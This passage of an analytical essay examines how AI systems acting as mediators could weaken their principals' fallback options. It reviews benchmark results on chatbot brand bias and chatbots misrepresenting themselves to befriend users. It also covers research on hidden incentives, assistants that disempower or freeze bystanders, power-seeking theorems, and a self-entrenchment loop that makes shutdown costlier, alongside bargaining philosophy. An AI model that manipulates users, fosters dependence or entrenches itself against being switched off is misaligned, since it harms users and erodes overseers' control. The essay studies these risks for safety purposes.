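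Brand bias appeared in 29% of the relevant answers on average. GPT-4 had the highest rate, at 64%, and Mistral 7B the lowest, at 1%. GPT-4 was also one of the strongest models tested and Mistral 7B one of the weakest, so some of the difference may be deserved praise that the judges counted as bias. Gemini, one of the judges, was also more lenient than the others about brand bias in Gemini models.

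The score for *user retention* was much higher, averaging 77% and ranging from 41% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 97% for Llama 3 70B. Despite its name, this category measures whether a chatbot tries to form a friendship with the user, especially by misrepresenting what it is, not whether it tries to stop the user leaving. Such a friendship might make a user reluctant to switch, but the benchmark doesn't test whether it does.

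Kran and colleagues' results don't establish their claim that some models are "explicitly designed" to favour their developers' products. A model might favour its maker because somebody trained it to, or because its training text happened to contain a lot of favourable material. The tests also left out the hidden instructions that companies add to their chatbots, so they couldn't have detected an instruction to recommend the company's own service, which would be direct evidence of intent. The prompts were meant to provoke bad answers, so 29% isn't the rate in everyday use. All the models date from 2024 or earlier and have since been superseded.

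### Can competition prevent this?

There is a serious case that these tactics will fail in a competitive market, because if one provider mistreats its customers, another can profit by treating them better. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) shows that competition can protect customers this way even if every provider is self-interested. In one example, a drug company supplies a medical AI system and wants doctors to prescribe its products.

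Their result requires each user's interests to be roughly a weighted mix of what the providers want from that user, with no negative weights. Any change that helps the user must then help at least one provider, and that provider has a reason to offer it. If providers can tailor their systems to each user, every user does nearly as well in equilibrium as with a perfectly loyal provider that knew only what all the providers know. If every user must get the same system, the condition isn't enough, and in some equilibria the systems can give users almost no useful information. Collina and colleagues tested the condition on survey data, with demographic groups as the users and language models as the providers. It held approximately, and more closely with more providers, though some groups remained hard to serve.

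Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, also give a provider's customers a better fallback. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyzes competing firms that buy access to a single provider's AI model. When a firm bargains over its fee, its fallback is what it would earn without the model while all its competitors have it, which is the position Ash, Birch and Cedar were in.

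Suppose two firms sell fairly similar products, and AI cuts their unit costs from 0.5 to 0.3, including the cost of running the model. For a market of size 1,000 and a substitutability of 0.5, Tsoy's profit formula gives each firm 40 if neither has AI. A firm without AI earns only 30 if its competitor has it. If both have it, each earns 78 before paying for access. The provider could therefore charge each firm a flat fee of up to 48, leaving both with 30, which is less than they earned before AI existed. (This leaves out spending on safety, the main subject of Tsoy's paper.)

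The highest possible fee falls from 48 to 14 if there is also a free open-weight model that is somewhat worse and cuts costs only to 0.35, because a firm that refuses the provider's offer can then use the open model and earn 64. The lower limit holds even if neither firm ever uses the open model.

Customers switch providers when switching is easy. OpenRouter is a marketplace that lets developers send requests to many models. Taboga estimates that closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI handled 64% of its traffic in January 2025 and 23% in July 2026, although their total use there grew almost fortyfold. One start-up, Lindy, reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to the Chinese model DeepSeek to save several million dollars. Microsoft, which could have steered its office customers towards OpenAI's models, let them choose Claude for more tasks in March 2026. Besanson attributes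 this restraint to competition and regulatory scrutiny.

European law adds some protection. The General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right to a machine-readable copy of personal data they have provided to a service, if the service processes it automatically under a contract or with their consent. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, requires cloud and online software providers to help customers switch. Providers can't require more than two months' notice, and the 2023 text of the law bans switching charges from 12 January 2027. Neither law makes everything portable. The personal data right covers what a user provided, so it may not cover conclusions an assistant has drawn about her, and a copy of her chat history won't reconnect her tools.

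Competition law can address exclusion only in some cases. The Meta investigation falls under Article 102 of the EU treaty, on abuse of a dominant position, as Steptoe's *Must Meta open WhatsApp to competing AI assistants* explains. Agence Europe's *Meta has five days to restore free access to its WhatsApp platform* reports that the Commission has provisionally found Meta dominant in European messaging, through WhatsApp, since at least January 2023. A smaller provider that locked in its customers would not face the same duty.

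Switching models is also unusually easy on OpenRouter, so its figures don't show how readily an office would replace an assistant that knows its staff and runs its calendar. Open weights are most useful to people who have suitable hardware and expertise or can find a company to run the model for them. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, demand exceeded capacity within days, and the company temporarily stopped taking new subscribers.

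### Power after sign-up

The strongest theoretical result in favor of competition, from Collina and colleagues, depends on providers committing to how their systems will behave before users compare them and choose. The paper justifies this assumption on the grounds that training a new model takes a long time. But a provider can change its prices, its terms or an export tool in a day. Meta, for example, withdrew the terms under which companies had brought their assistants to WhatsApp.

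Besanson uses the phrase "open early, closed late" for a supplier that treats developers well while they are deciding what to build on, then worse once they have committed. Suppose a developer could earn 10 a year with another supplier, but moving would cost 3. Once the developer has committed, the supplier can worsen its service until the developer earns only 7 without losing them. A participation constraint based on the developer's current fallback would allow this, since leaving would also net 7. Developers who expect this treatment may refuse to sign up, and then some worthwhile products never get built.

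Competition for new customers can offset this power if everyone foresees it. Say two identical providers each spend 1 a year to serve a customer, and switching after the first year costs the customer 3. In the second year, her provider can charge 4, because switching to a rival would cost her 1 for the service plus 3 for the switch. Both providers know this, so they compete to sign her up by offering a credit of 2 in the first year. Over the two years she pays 2 in total, which is what it costs to serve her.

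That calculation fails if the provider can make leaving harder after she has joined. If removing the export tool raises her cost of leaving from 3 to 5, the provider can charge her 6 in the second year. She got a credit of 2 because providers expected to charge her 4 later, so nobody compensated her for the extra 2. A provider that is still recruiting might hold back to protect its reputation. It has less reason to do so if new customers can't see how it treats existing ones, or if it already has most of the customers it expects to get.

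## Would an AI system learn to do this by itself?

A scheduler could make B's alternatives worse without anyone choosing that, if its training happened to reward the behaviour. By contrast, people at Meta wrote the terms that kept rival assistants out of WhatsApp, and someone at a provider would have to decide to remove an export tool. Because the scheduler's incentive would come from training rather than fees, even a charity's free scheduler might learn to make office managers redundant.

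### Three conditions

A system will learn to worsen a principal's fallback as a way to score better on its objective only if three conditions hold. A worse fallback must raise its score, its actions must be able to affect the fallback, and its training or planning must look far enough ahead to attribute the later gain to the action.

The total-maximising scheduler meets the first condition while B's fallback is above 2, because lowering the fallback by one point raises the best total the scheduler can reach by 1/3. This assumes that B's refusals are part of the scheduler's training. If B can reject plans and a rejected plan scores nothing, the scheduler will learn that refusals lower its score. If an auditor checks the participation constraint afterwards and the result never feeds back into training, B's fallback has no effect on the scheduler's score.

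The second condition is easy to meet in a real office. A scheduler that can only propose meeting times can't dismiss B's office manager, but it can take over the work that keeps her in practice. The condition may not be met in training. If the provider trains the scheduler on simulated offices whose fallbacks never change, it can't learn from that training to lower them.

For the third condition, suppose that cutting the manager out lowers this month's total by 0.1, because she knows things about the staff that the scheduler doesn't. After a month without practice she is slower, B's fallback drops from 4 to 3, and the scheduler can raise each later month's total by 0.33. A scheduler scored on each month separately loses 0.1 by cutting her out and gets no credit for the later gain, while one scored over two months gains 0.23. A system that reasons about the future could also predict this gain,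 even if it had never been rewarded for such a move.

### Short-sighted learners

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) identifies ways that a seemingly easy safeguard, scoring a system only on immediate results, can fail. The paper calls an incentive *present* if a behaviour would improve the learner's score, and *revealed* if the learner would pick up the behaviour given enough capacity and training. An incentive that is present but not revealed is *hidden*. In these terms, the first two conditions make an incentive present and the third reveals it.

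In one test, a very simple learner played a repeated prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating lowered its reward by 0.5 in the current round and raised it by 1 in the next. A learner that always cooperates therefore averages 0 per round, while one that always defects averages −0.5. But the researchers trained the learner on the current round's reward alone, so it should have defected, and with ordinary training it almost always did.

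They then added an outer layer called population-based training, which trains several learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each learner still learned only from the current round, but those that happened to cooperate tended to score better later, and the procedure copied them. With large populations, the learners often ended up cooperating. Cooperation is harmless in this game, but the learners were accepting a lower score now for a higher one later, which the researchers had tried to rule out.

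A provider could build an outer layer like this without meaning to. Suppose it trains schedulers on monthly scores, but each quarter it keeps the versions with the best renewal rates. It would tend to keep a version that had made office managers redundant, because that version's customers would find it harder to go back to scheduling without it. The scheduler would then have the same incentive as the provider, although nobody put it in the training objective.

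Some learners failed the test even when Krueger and colleagues set them to ignore the future and used no outer layer. Q-learning, a standard training method, ended up cooperating 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. The researchers attribute this to the fact that a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the last round, so cooperation tends to coincide with high scores and gets the credit for them.

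The researchers proposed repeatedly moving learners between copies of the environment, so that a different learner collected the benefit of each investment. For schedulers, this would mean rotating versions between offices. The remedy worked fairly well in the simple tests, although one setting still produced cooperation up to 20% of the time. It didn't work in a simulation of news recommendation, where population-based training improved accuracy but also made users' interests drift further. The extra drift appeared only in learners that were more than 60% accurate, which suggests that weak systems may look safe because they can't yet exploit the incentive. The learners were tiny by today's standards, and the researchers had built the possibility of drift into the simulation. The experiments therefore show that the mechanism exists, but not how often it operates in large models.

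As Krueger and colleagues point out, hiding an incentive also doesn't prevent the behaviour, because a system can still do it by accident or for some other reason.

### Helping one person at another's expense

A manager's scheduling assistant might keep reserving the few good meeting rooms, making it harder for everyone else to organise their work. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) give this example in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*. They trained assistants to help one user and measured the effect on a bystander.

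They measured a person's influence by *empowerment*, the mutual information between her next few actions and the state that follows:

E_B(s) = I(her next H actions; the state after H steps), starting from state s.

Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reveals about another. If a bystander picks at random among four moves that lead to four different places, her empowerment over one move is 2 bits. If she is locked in, so every move leaves her where she is, her empowerment is zero. The experiments measured empowerment over three steps.

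Let J_B(π) be the bystander's empowerment added up over a whole episode in which the assistant follows policy π, with later steps counting for less. The disempowerment that a trained assistant causes is

D_B = J_B(reference assistant) − J_B(trained assistant).

The assistant disempowers the bystander if D_B is positive. In the experiments, the reference assistant acted at random.

The paper's theorem concerns *tradeoff actions*, which raise the user's empowerment and lower the bystander's by at least δ. Let η measure how much more often the trained assistant takes such actions than the reference assistant does, summed over the episode. Let ε be the most that the bystander gains from everything else the assistant does. Then the assistant disempowers the bystander if

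ηδ > ε.

This mostly restates that the losses are larger than the gains. But it does draw attention to how often an assistant takes tradeoff actions, which depends on its training as well as the layout.

The test worlds were 5×5 grids with walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander each walked towards a goal, scored a point on reaching it, and got a new goal. The assistant moved boxes. Its objective was either to maximise the user's empowerment or to infer her goal and help her reach it. Neither objective included the bystander. The table gives the share of 100 randomly generated layouts in which the assistant disempowered the bystander.

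| What the assistant could do | Maximise the user's empowerment | Infer the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The choice of objective made a large difference to the two stronger assistants but no significant difference to the two weaker ones. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference, so it froze her whenever she came near the user. The other assistant's calculations already assumed the bystander would move at random, which gave it less reason to stop her. Greater capability didn't reliably increase harm, and under the empowerment objective the most capable assistant did the least harm.

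The assistants also disempowered bystanders in other ways. One occupied the bystander's goal. Another left her trapped in a corner because freeing her would not have helped the user. Similarly, a scheduler that maximises the total has no reason to help train B's next office manager.

The paper counts any drop in empowerment, so an assistant with no systematic effect on bystanders could score close to 50% by chance. Within the reported range of 27% to 96%, the 96% is therefore much stronger evidence than the 43%. The paper also compares the assistant with a random one, whereas judging the effect on a fallback requires a comparison with no assistant. And the bystander followed a fixed routine, whereas a real one might complain or leave.

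The freezing case comes closest to meeting the three conditions. The bystander obstructed something the assistant's objective rewarded, the assistant could stop her, and its training covered whole episodes. B's veto obstructs the scheduler in much the same way.

Including the bystander in the objective helped, at a price. In a further set of 110 layouts, an assistant that maximised only the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106. Training it on the sum of both people's empowerment raised the bystander's in 52% of those and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals. (*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) goes further and proposes human power itself as an AI system's objective.)

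### Conversations that users like

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens between real people and a deployed assistant, which grid worlds can't show. It covered 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain did the research at Anthropic, which makes Claude. To protect privacy, language models read and rated the conversations, and the researchers saw only summaries of groups of them. On a test set, more than 95% of the models' ratings were within one step of a human's rating on a four-step scale.

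In this study, a conversation disempowers someone if it leaves her with false beliefs, with value judgements that aren't really her own, or with actions that go against her values. Because transcripts rarely show what a person's values are, the researchers mainly rated the *potential* for each kind of harm. Severe potential for false beliefs, such as when the AI confirms a user's delusion, was the most common, appearing in 0.076% of conversations. Severe potential for each of the other two harms appeared in between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations.

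Evidence that harm had actually happened was rarer. Users appeared to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them in 0.048% of conversations, and to have acted against their values in 0.018%, for example by sending a message the assistant had drafted and then regretting it. These are probably underestimates, because people don't always come back to tell a chatbot that they regret its advice. Moderate or severe potential for harm was present in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but under 1% of those on software.

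These rates don't measure fallbacks. Sharma and colleagues exclude the loss of a skill, such as navigating by the stars, unless a person needs it to see the world accurately or to act on her values, so an office manager who forgot how to schedule would not normally count. The study looked at reliance separately. Severely reliant users said things like "my brain cannot hold structure alone" or asked whether to shower or eat first. Among users with moderate or severe reliance, about a quarter had no other working source of support, which is close to having no fallback.

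User ratings are more relevant to what a system would learn. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users marked with a thumbs up or down, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs up than average. So did conversations in which the user seemed to have actually adopted a false belief. Ratings fell well below average only when users had acted against their values or accepted value judgements that weren't their own, and in those cases users often expressed regret.

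Developers often train assistants with a *preference model*, which predicts which answers people will like and so supplies the training score. Sharma and colleagues tested one on 360 prompts written to tempt an assistant into taking over a user's judgement. They generated 32 answers to each prompt and looked at which ones the model scored highest. Choosing by its scores made disempowering answers neither much more nor much less common. Ordinary preference training may therefore not push hard towards disempowerment, but on this evidence it doesn't push against it either. (The prompts were artificial, and the model that graded the answers was inconsistent.)

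If users do like answers that make them more dependent, a system could learn to give such answers without meeting the third condition, because the reward arrives at the end of the conversation, long before any user's fallback gets worse. But the system would be learning to please users, with dependence as a side effect, and it would stop giving those answers if users stopped liking them. A system that weakens fallbacks for later gain would look for another way to do so, though thumbs-up ratings alone aren't enough to tell the two apart.

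### Keeping one's own options

A much broader argument is that capable AI systems will seek power whatever their goals, because power is useful for almost anything. Its best-known mathematical support is a set of theorems that Alexander Turner and co-authors published in 2021. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) restates the theorems and then criticises them.

The theorems concern an agent that moves between states and collects a reward in each. Turner and co-authors define the power of a state s as

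Power(s) = [(1 − γ)/γ] × E[V*(s) − R(s)].

Here V*(s) is the most reward the agent could collect starting from s, and R(s) is the reward for s itself, which is excluded because power concerns the future. The agent's patience is γ, between 0 and 1. E averages over the reward functions the agent might have, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite for very patient agents.

The first theorem compares two states. If the futures available from one include a copy of those available from the other, apart from the names of the states, then the first has at least as much power in most cases. Here "most" means that if any set of rewards is shuffled among the states, at least as many shuffles will favour the first state as the second. By the second theorem, moving towards the larger set of futures is also optimal at least as often as moving towards the smaller one, provided that the agent can't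 reach the larger set by some other route.

For example, suppose an agent can either switch itself off for good or enter a room and settle in any of three places. If four different rewards are assigned at random, one to being off and one to each place, a patient agent will enter the room three times out of four, because that is how often the best reward is there.

Neither theorem involves another agent. Turner and co-authors conjecture that very patient agents will tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of others, but they don't prove it. The argument also requires that other people's options trade off against the agent's own.

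Gaining power doesn't always mean taking it from others. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, describes friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that any of them could decide the toppings. Each has complete power over the order without reducing anyone else's. Power becomes at least partly rivalrous when people want different things and won't give way.

Jacob Stavrianos and Turner proved in a 2021 post, *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, that in a constant-sum game, where one side's gain is always the other's loss, the players' power adds up to at least the fixed total payoff. It equals that total exactly when every player is responding as well as possible to the others. Two beginners at chess can both have the power to win, since each could exploit the other's mistakes. If neither made mistakes, one could gain power only if the other lost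 it. At the opposite extreme, where all players want the same thing, *game theoretic alignment in terms of attainable utility* reports a partial result that power isn't scarce.

The participation constraint makes B's options compete with the scheduler's, even though the game is not constant-sum (plan X totals 12 and plan Y totals 11). B's right to refuse limits how often the scheduler can choose X, and that limit disappears once B's fallback falls to 2. So a binding constraint based on the current fallback supplies the step that Turner and co-authors left as a conjecture.

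Tarsney's theorems then apply fairly directly. They concern an agent whose goals are random, meaning that each outcome is equally likely to be the one it prefers. If one choice leaves such an agent with every option that another does, plus more, the agent is more likely to take the first. Suppose the scheduler could lower B's fallback from 4 to 2 with no downside for itself, and was equally likely to prefer plan X or plan Y. If it preferred X, it would always lower the fallback. If it preferred Y, it would be indifferent, and if it then decided by coin toss, it would lower the fallback three times in four overall. If lowering the fallback had even a tiny downside for the scheduler, it would do so only when it preferred X, which is half the time.

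That calculation treats plan X as the same outcome whether or not B still has an office manager to go back to. If the scheduler's objective also included B's independence, lowering B's fallback would lower plan X's score, and the theorem would no longer apply.

### The critics

Thorstad's main objection is that agents don't always pursue what would be useful to them. Money would help most people achieve their goals, yet few would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they care about other things too. The argument leads to catastrophe only if AI systems want power so much that they would accept the permanent disempowerment of humanity to get it, and the theorems don't come close to proving that.

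He also objects to counting how many ways of shuffling the rewards favour avoiding shutdown. Someone who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100 could in principle have had the two values swapped. That person's upbringing made the swap very unlikely, and giving them more options, such as blackmail and murder, doesn't make it any likelier. Training shapes an AI system's goals in a similar way, though less reliably, so the share of possible goals that favour avoiding shutdown is weak evidence about a trained system.

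Another of Thorstad's examples replaces the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where the agent can count sheep but can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the second theorem implies that most agents will go there. Either building a Dreamland is an easy fix for the danger, or a sensible agent would see that all those states are much the same, in which case counting states was never a good guide to behaviour.

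Thorstad and Tarsney both report an argument by J. Dmitri Gallow, who accepts that agents may tend to keep their options open. Gallow argues, however, that disempowering people can close options, for example by leaving the agent with fewer others to interact with. Gallow also warns that some definitions of power, such as being able to pursue one's ends without cost, make it trivially true that power is useful.

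Tarsney replies that even simple results have consequences. An agent that would gain from more power in his strongest sense will give something up or take some risk to get it, and survival and information both count as forms of power. He also notes that a 50% chance of the first superintelligent system seeking power would be quite enough to worry about.

Tarsney also concedes that most real choices open some options and close others, and that no general ranking by power can predict what an agent with unknown goals will choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One choice lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. The other lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the rest at 1/6 each. An agent that wants only to avoid one outcome prefers the first choice, because it can rule that outcome out, while an agent that wants only one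 outcome prefers the second, which gives it a 1/2 chance instead of 1/3. Tarsney concludes that the argument is most predictive for agents with a good chance of near-total power, and may predict little in a world where many agents hold each other in check.

The claim about mediators is narrower, so these criticisms weaken it less. Somebody chose the scheduler's objective and its shadow price is 1/3, so the claim doesn't require guessing the goals of an unknown system. Nor does it require a system that wants to dominate the world. Thorstad reports that GPT-4o, told to cure cancer as fast as possible, refused to give people tumours to speed up the research. This is some evidence that language models recognise a monstrous plan. It is weaker evidence that they would refuse to take over an office manager's work, since each step of that would look like good service.

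The bank-robbery point still applies, because a scheduler may have other aims, such as honesty or B's long-term interests, that outweigh a gain of 1/3 per point. Turner has since warned, in a note at the top of Stavrianos's post, that treating reward functions as goals is a misconception. In his view, a reward often works more like a setting for how strongly each training example changes the system. A scheduler trained to raise the total might therefore develop habits that usually raise it, which may or may not include lowering fallbacks.

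### A loop of self-entrenchment

If a system does lower fallbacks, the effect could reinforce itself. A principal with a worse fallback will put up with more before leaving, which gives the system more latitude to lower the fallback further. Each round also leaves users worse off if they switch the system off, so they become steadily less willing to do it. The system therefore needn't steer away from shutdown, as Turner and co-authors' agents do.

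Suppose a service is worth 10 to a user whose fallback is 6. Doing without it would cost her the gap, which is 4. If the gap grows by 10% each period, her fallback after t periods is

10 − 4 × 1.1^t.

After five periods, the gap is about 6.44 and the fallback is about 3.56. A participation constraint based on her current fallback originally required the service to leave her with at least 6, but would now let it leave her with only about 3.56.

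The 10% growth rate is an assumption, not an estimate from any real service. It represents the idea that the more a user stands to lose by leaving, the faster her fallback can fall. If the fallback fell by 0.4 each period without feedback, it would be 4 after five periods, which is hard to tell apart from the 3.56 with feedback. After nine periods, it would be 2.4 without feedback and 0.57 with it. Much of the fallback would therefore be gone before anyone could be confident that a feedback loop was operating.

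Several things could stop it. If a rival service would leave the user with 5 after its fee and the trouble of switching, her fallback can't fall below 5, and the loop ends in the third period unless the system can weaken the rival too. Continuing may also stop serving the system's objective, as happens with the total-maximising scheduler once B's fallback reaches 2. A system that neither plans ahead nor gets credit for later gains has no incentive to start, although its users' skills may still fade. A user who sees what is happening can rebuild her fallback early, before her loss from a period without the service grows from 4 to 6.44.

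Giving each principal their own AI system to watch over their fallback might also help. Kulveit (2025), in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, supports the idea but doubts it would be enough. Companies and governments would have AI systems too, probably with far more computing power, and those systems could coordinate more easily than millions of personal assistants with different loyalties. He thinks individuals would also need something like a state whose purpose is to empower its citizens.

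## Should a worsened fallback count in the bargain?

Suppose a principal's fallback was worth 4 when it signed up and is worth 2 now. If the next round of bargaining starts from 2, the principal will usually get a worse deal. Long before AI mediators existed, philosophers and economists were debating whether it is fair for an agreement's terms to reflect one party's weakness when another party caused it.

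### Three places to start

In *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, Nash (1953) extended his theory of bargaining to cases where the parties can threaten each other. Each party commits to what it will do if the talks fail. They then choose the deal with the highest Nash product, measured from the payoffs that the threats would produce. Those payoffs are the *threat point* if neither party could get a better deal by changing its threat.

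A threat can greatly change a deal even if nobody carries it out. In an example from Treutlein's *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023), two players would normally get 3 each without an agreement. If they bargain from there, they get 4 each. But the second player can also make a move that lowers its own payoff by 1 and the first player's by 6. If it threatens that move, bargaining starts from −3 for the first player and 2 for the second, and the deal gives them 2.5 and 4.75. The first player ends up with less than the 3 it would have had without bargaining.

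The threat point makes most sense for parties who really can bind themselves. An arbitrator who proposed 4 each would be ignoring a move that the second player has and could use. But people often can't credibly commit to hurting themselves, as Treutlein notes, and a rational party arguably shouldn't give in to coercion anyway. (Some later bargaining solutions try to resist threats.)

The economist James Buchanan started from what people would actually do without an agreement, including theft. *Liberties, Not Rights* (Torek 1994) describes his example, in which fixed amounts of the only scarce good fall from the sky on two people. Each can spend effort taking the other's share and guarding their own, and Buchanan calls the stable result the natural distribution. Suppose each person receives 10 units, and theft and defence waste 4 units in total, leaving the stronger person with 12 and the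 weaker with 4. If they agree to stop and split the saving equally, the stronger gets 14 and the weaker gets 6. Both gain from the agreement, and neither has to bluff to reach it, because the theft was worth committing without one.

Gauthier (1986), in *Morals by agreement*, rejects both Buchanan's starting point and the threat point, which he associates with John Harsanyi. He would remove every gain anyone made by worsening another person's situation and let people bargain from what is left. In Buchanan's world, he thinks each person should keep the 10 units that fall on them.

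He calls this condition the *proviso*, after John Locke's requirement that anyone who takes land from the commons leave "enough, and as good" for others. The proviso forbids Ann to better her situation by worsening Ben's, unless she would otherwise end up worse off herself. Ann worsens Ben's situation if he would be better off if she were absent, and she betters her own through dealing with him if she does better than she would if he were absent.

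Suppose Ann and Ben fish in the same river, and Ann's waste kills fish downstream, where Ben lives. If they have no other dealings, she hasn't violated Gauthier's proviso, because she is no better off than if Ben weren't there. Once they trade, however, the pollution also makes Ben buy more of Ann's fish. She now profits from reducing his catch, which was his fallback, and Gauthier requires her to compensate him in full.

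### Would people keep a coerced bargain?

Gauthier also argues that a bargain won't last if its starting point was created by coercion. He imagines a society of masters and slaves, in which the masters use part of what they take from the slaves to force them to work. Compared with slavery, both groups would gain if the masters gave up coercion and the slaves carried on working voluntarily, on slightly better terms. But the slaves accepted those terms only because of the coercion, so once it ends, they have no reason to go on serving the masters.

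He says much the same about Buchanan's world, where the weaker person would give 4 of her 10 units to somebody who no longer steals. According to Torek, Gauthier calls the threat of renewed theft unreal because it would benefit nobody. Giving up the units would also encourage other people to use coercion before they bargain.

The point about encouragement is sound, but the threat is sometimes real. If the weaker person stops paying, the stronger has 10 and could get 12 by going back to theft. The threat would be empty if theft gave him only 9. A coerced bargain is therefore more likely to last when one side has a large advantage and gains a lot from coercion. Gauthier partly concedes this when he says that cooperation without the proviso depends on ideologies, entrenched history and differences in technology, which undermine the equal rationality that his theory assumes. That assumption leaves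 out many of the cases in which a weak party most needs protection.

Torek also notices that Gauthier seems to rely on the same kind of threat that he rejects in Buchanan. In Gauthier's own theory of bargaining, people with more at stake feel more pressure to agree, partly because they fear that there will be no agreement.

### Who would accept the proviso?

Gauthier expects rational people to refuse unfair deals even when they would gain a little, because anyone known to accept a pittance will keep being offered one. Koons (1994), in *Gauthier and the Rationality of Justice*, discusses Jody Kraus and Jules Coleman's objection that the person who refuses gives up the gain, while everybody benefits from the deterrent. In one of Koons's examples, somebody who faces one fair partner and one exploiter gets a payoff of 2 by dealing only with the fair partner and 3 by dealing with both.

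Koons would therefore have people shun both exploiters and anyone who deals with them. In a four-person example, a person who starts dealing with an exploiter then sees their payoff fall from 3 to 1, because a fair partner stops dealing with them. Shunning works only if enough people do it. A society in which everyone tolerates exploiters is also stable, though worse for the people they exploit.

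Even people who insist on fairness have to agree on what it means. Koons compares this to a coordination problem in which each person prefers a different standard but would rather share either one than have none, so historical precedent may decide which they adopt. Torek accepts the proviso for the sake of argument, but he mentions Samuel Freeman's doubt that self-interested people would converge on any one system of property. If they wouldn't, it is also unclear whether they would accept the proviso.

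Torek's own objection is that the proviso doesn't protect what Gauthier thinks it does. Suppose Ann takes some of the good that bounced off Ben's head. If Ben hadn't been there, it would have landed on the ground and she could have taken it anyway. She is no better off than she would have been without him, so she hasn't violated the proviso, and nothing guarantees Ben his 10 units. Similarly, if Ben farms a field that Ann would have farmed, she may take enough of his crop to make up for having to use poorer land. So no one can remove the gains people made at each other's expense without some view about what belonged to whom.

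Koons also argues that Gauthier doesn't need the proviso to discourage predation. Suppose people's shares depend on how they would fare in a fight. Two people who don't arm get 3 each, but if only one arms, that person gets 4 and the other gets 1. Both therefore arm, and they get 2 each. Koons would instead base the shares on a hypothetical fight in which people have their natural strengths but not the weapons or defences they have invested in. The strong would still get more than the weak, but nobody would gain by arming. Any starting point that the parties can't influence would remove the incentive to arm, so the incentive argument can't establish that Gauthier's is the right one.

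People can also shift the starting point without preying on anybody. In another of Koons's examples, three people who bargain separately get 2 each. If two of them first commit to bargaining as a bloc, the same rule for dividing the gains gives them 3 each and the third person 1.5.

### Coercive offers

A separate debate is about whether an offer can be coercive when the person making it created the need for it. *Coercive Wage Offers* (Zimmerman, 1981) discusses two of Robert Nozick's examples. In one, a slave owner who beats a slave every day offers to skip a beating if the slave does an unpleasant job. The offer leaves the slave better off than on an ordinary day, but worse off than if the owner met his obligation not to beat him at all. In the other, a dealer who normally sells an addict a dose for $20 demands an unpleasant task as well. The demand leaves the addict worse off than on an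 ordinary day, even if the dealer ought not to sell drugs at all. Nozick counts both proposals as threats because he lets the victim's preference decide which comparison to use.

Zimmerman wants a test for coercion that doesn't depend on anyone's rights. On his account, an offer is coercive if the recipient would strongly prefer to choose from a different, feasible situation, and the person making the offer prevents that. Suppose a factory owner kidnaps a man, abandons him on an island, then offers him a miserable job there. The island's other factory owner, who had no part in the kidnapping, makes the same offer. Zimmerman thinks both of them exploit the man but only the kidnapper coerces him.

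In *Coercion, contract and the limits of the market*, Basu (2007) agrees with Nozick's earlier view that coercion is a moral concept. Suppose somebody carrying belongings worth 100 walks through a dangerous neighbourhood, with an even chance of keeping everything or losing everything. The expected value is 50. A mugger takes only a watch worth 40, so the walker gets home with 60, more than expected, but the mugger still used coercion. By the same reasoning, foreseeing bad treatment doesn't take away a person's right to complain about it.

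Basu also describes a landlord who threatens to boycott a merchant if the merchant trades with a labourer who has turned the landlord down. Suppose the labourer gets 2 from other sources and 3 from trading with the merchant. She would normally refuse any arrangement that left her with less than 5, but under the threat she would accept just over 2. Nozick later argued that there is no coercion if everyone acts within their rights, and the landlord may trade with whomever he likes. Basu replies that the landlord still coerces the labourer if she has a moral claim to what she was getting from the merchant. Zimmerman's test would probably give the same answer without settling whether she has that claim, since the landlord is preventing her from getting the 5.

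### Causing, allowing and outcompeting

A person can cause a loss long before making an offer. In one of Zimmerman's cases, a man secretly removes the life jacket from a boat, knowing that its owner can't swim. If the boat later capsizes and he demands the owner's life savings for an easy rescue, his offer is coercive even though he didn't sink the boat. Zimmerman is also inclined to say that someone who corners the market in penicillin and charges an outrageous price coerces the buyers. If an accident had destroyed everyone else's supply, he says, the same price would be exploitation but not coercion.

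Intention may matter as well. Two prosecutors each charge a suspect with a serious crime and then offer a plea bargain. One believes the charge will succeed, while the other knows it is weak and brought it to frighten the suspect. Zimmerman thinks only the second prosecutor's offer is coercive, but he isn't sure whether coercion always requires such an intention.

Causing a loss can be hard to distinguish from failing to prevent one. Workers in Youngstown, Ohio, tried to buy a steel plant that its owner was closing. A study supported the plan, but the workers couldn't raise the money. Zimmerman leaves open whether those who controlled capital prevented a worker-owned alternative or merely declined to help it.

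A deal can be unfair even if the stronger party did nothing to cause the need. Basu recounts a 1903 case in which a tug's crew demanded £1,000 to help a vessel out of danger they hadn't caused. The vessel's master agreed, but the court later reduced the payment to £200.

If Ben outcompetes Ann by farming a field she wanted, Gauthier regards her loss as incidental, because Ben would have gained just as much if she had never existed. Hubin and Lambeth (1988), in *Providing for Rights*, show that losses from competition aren't always incidental. They imagine two farmers who each want to be the best in the valley. The better farmer enjoys beating a rival, and the worse one would rather have no rival than lose. The proviso then seems too strict, because the better farmer violates it merely by farming well.

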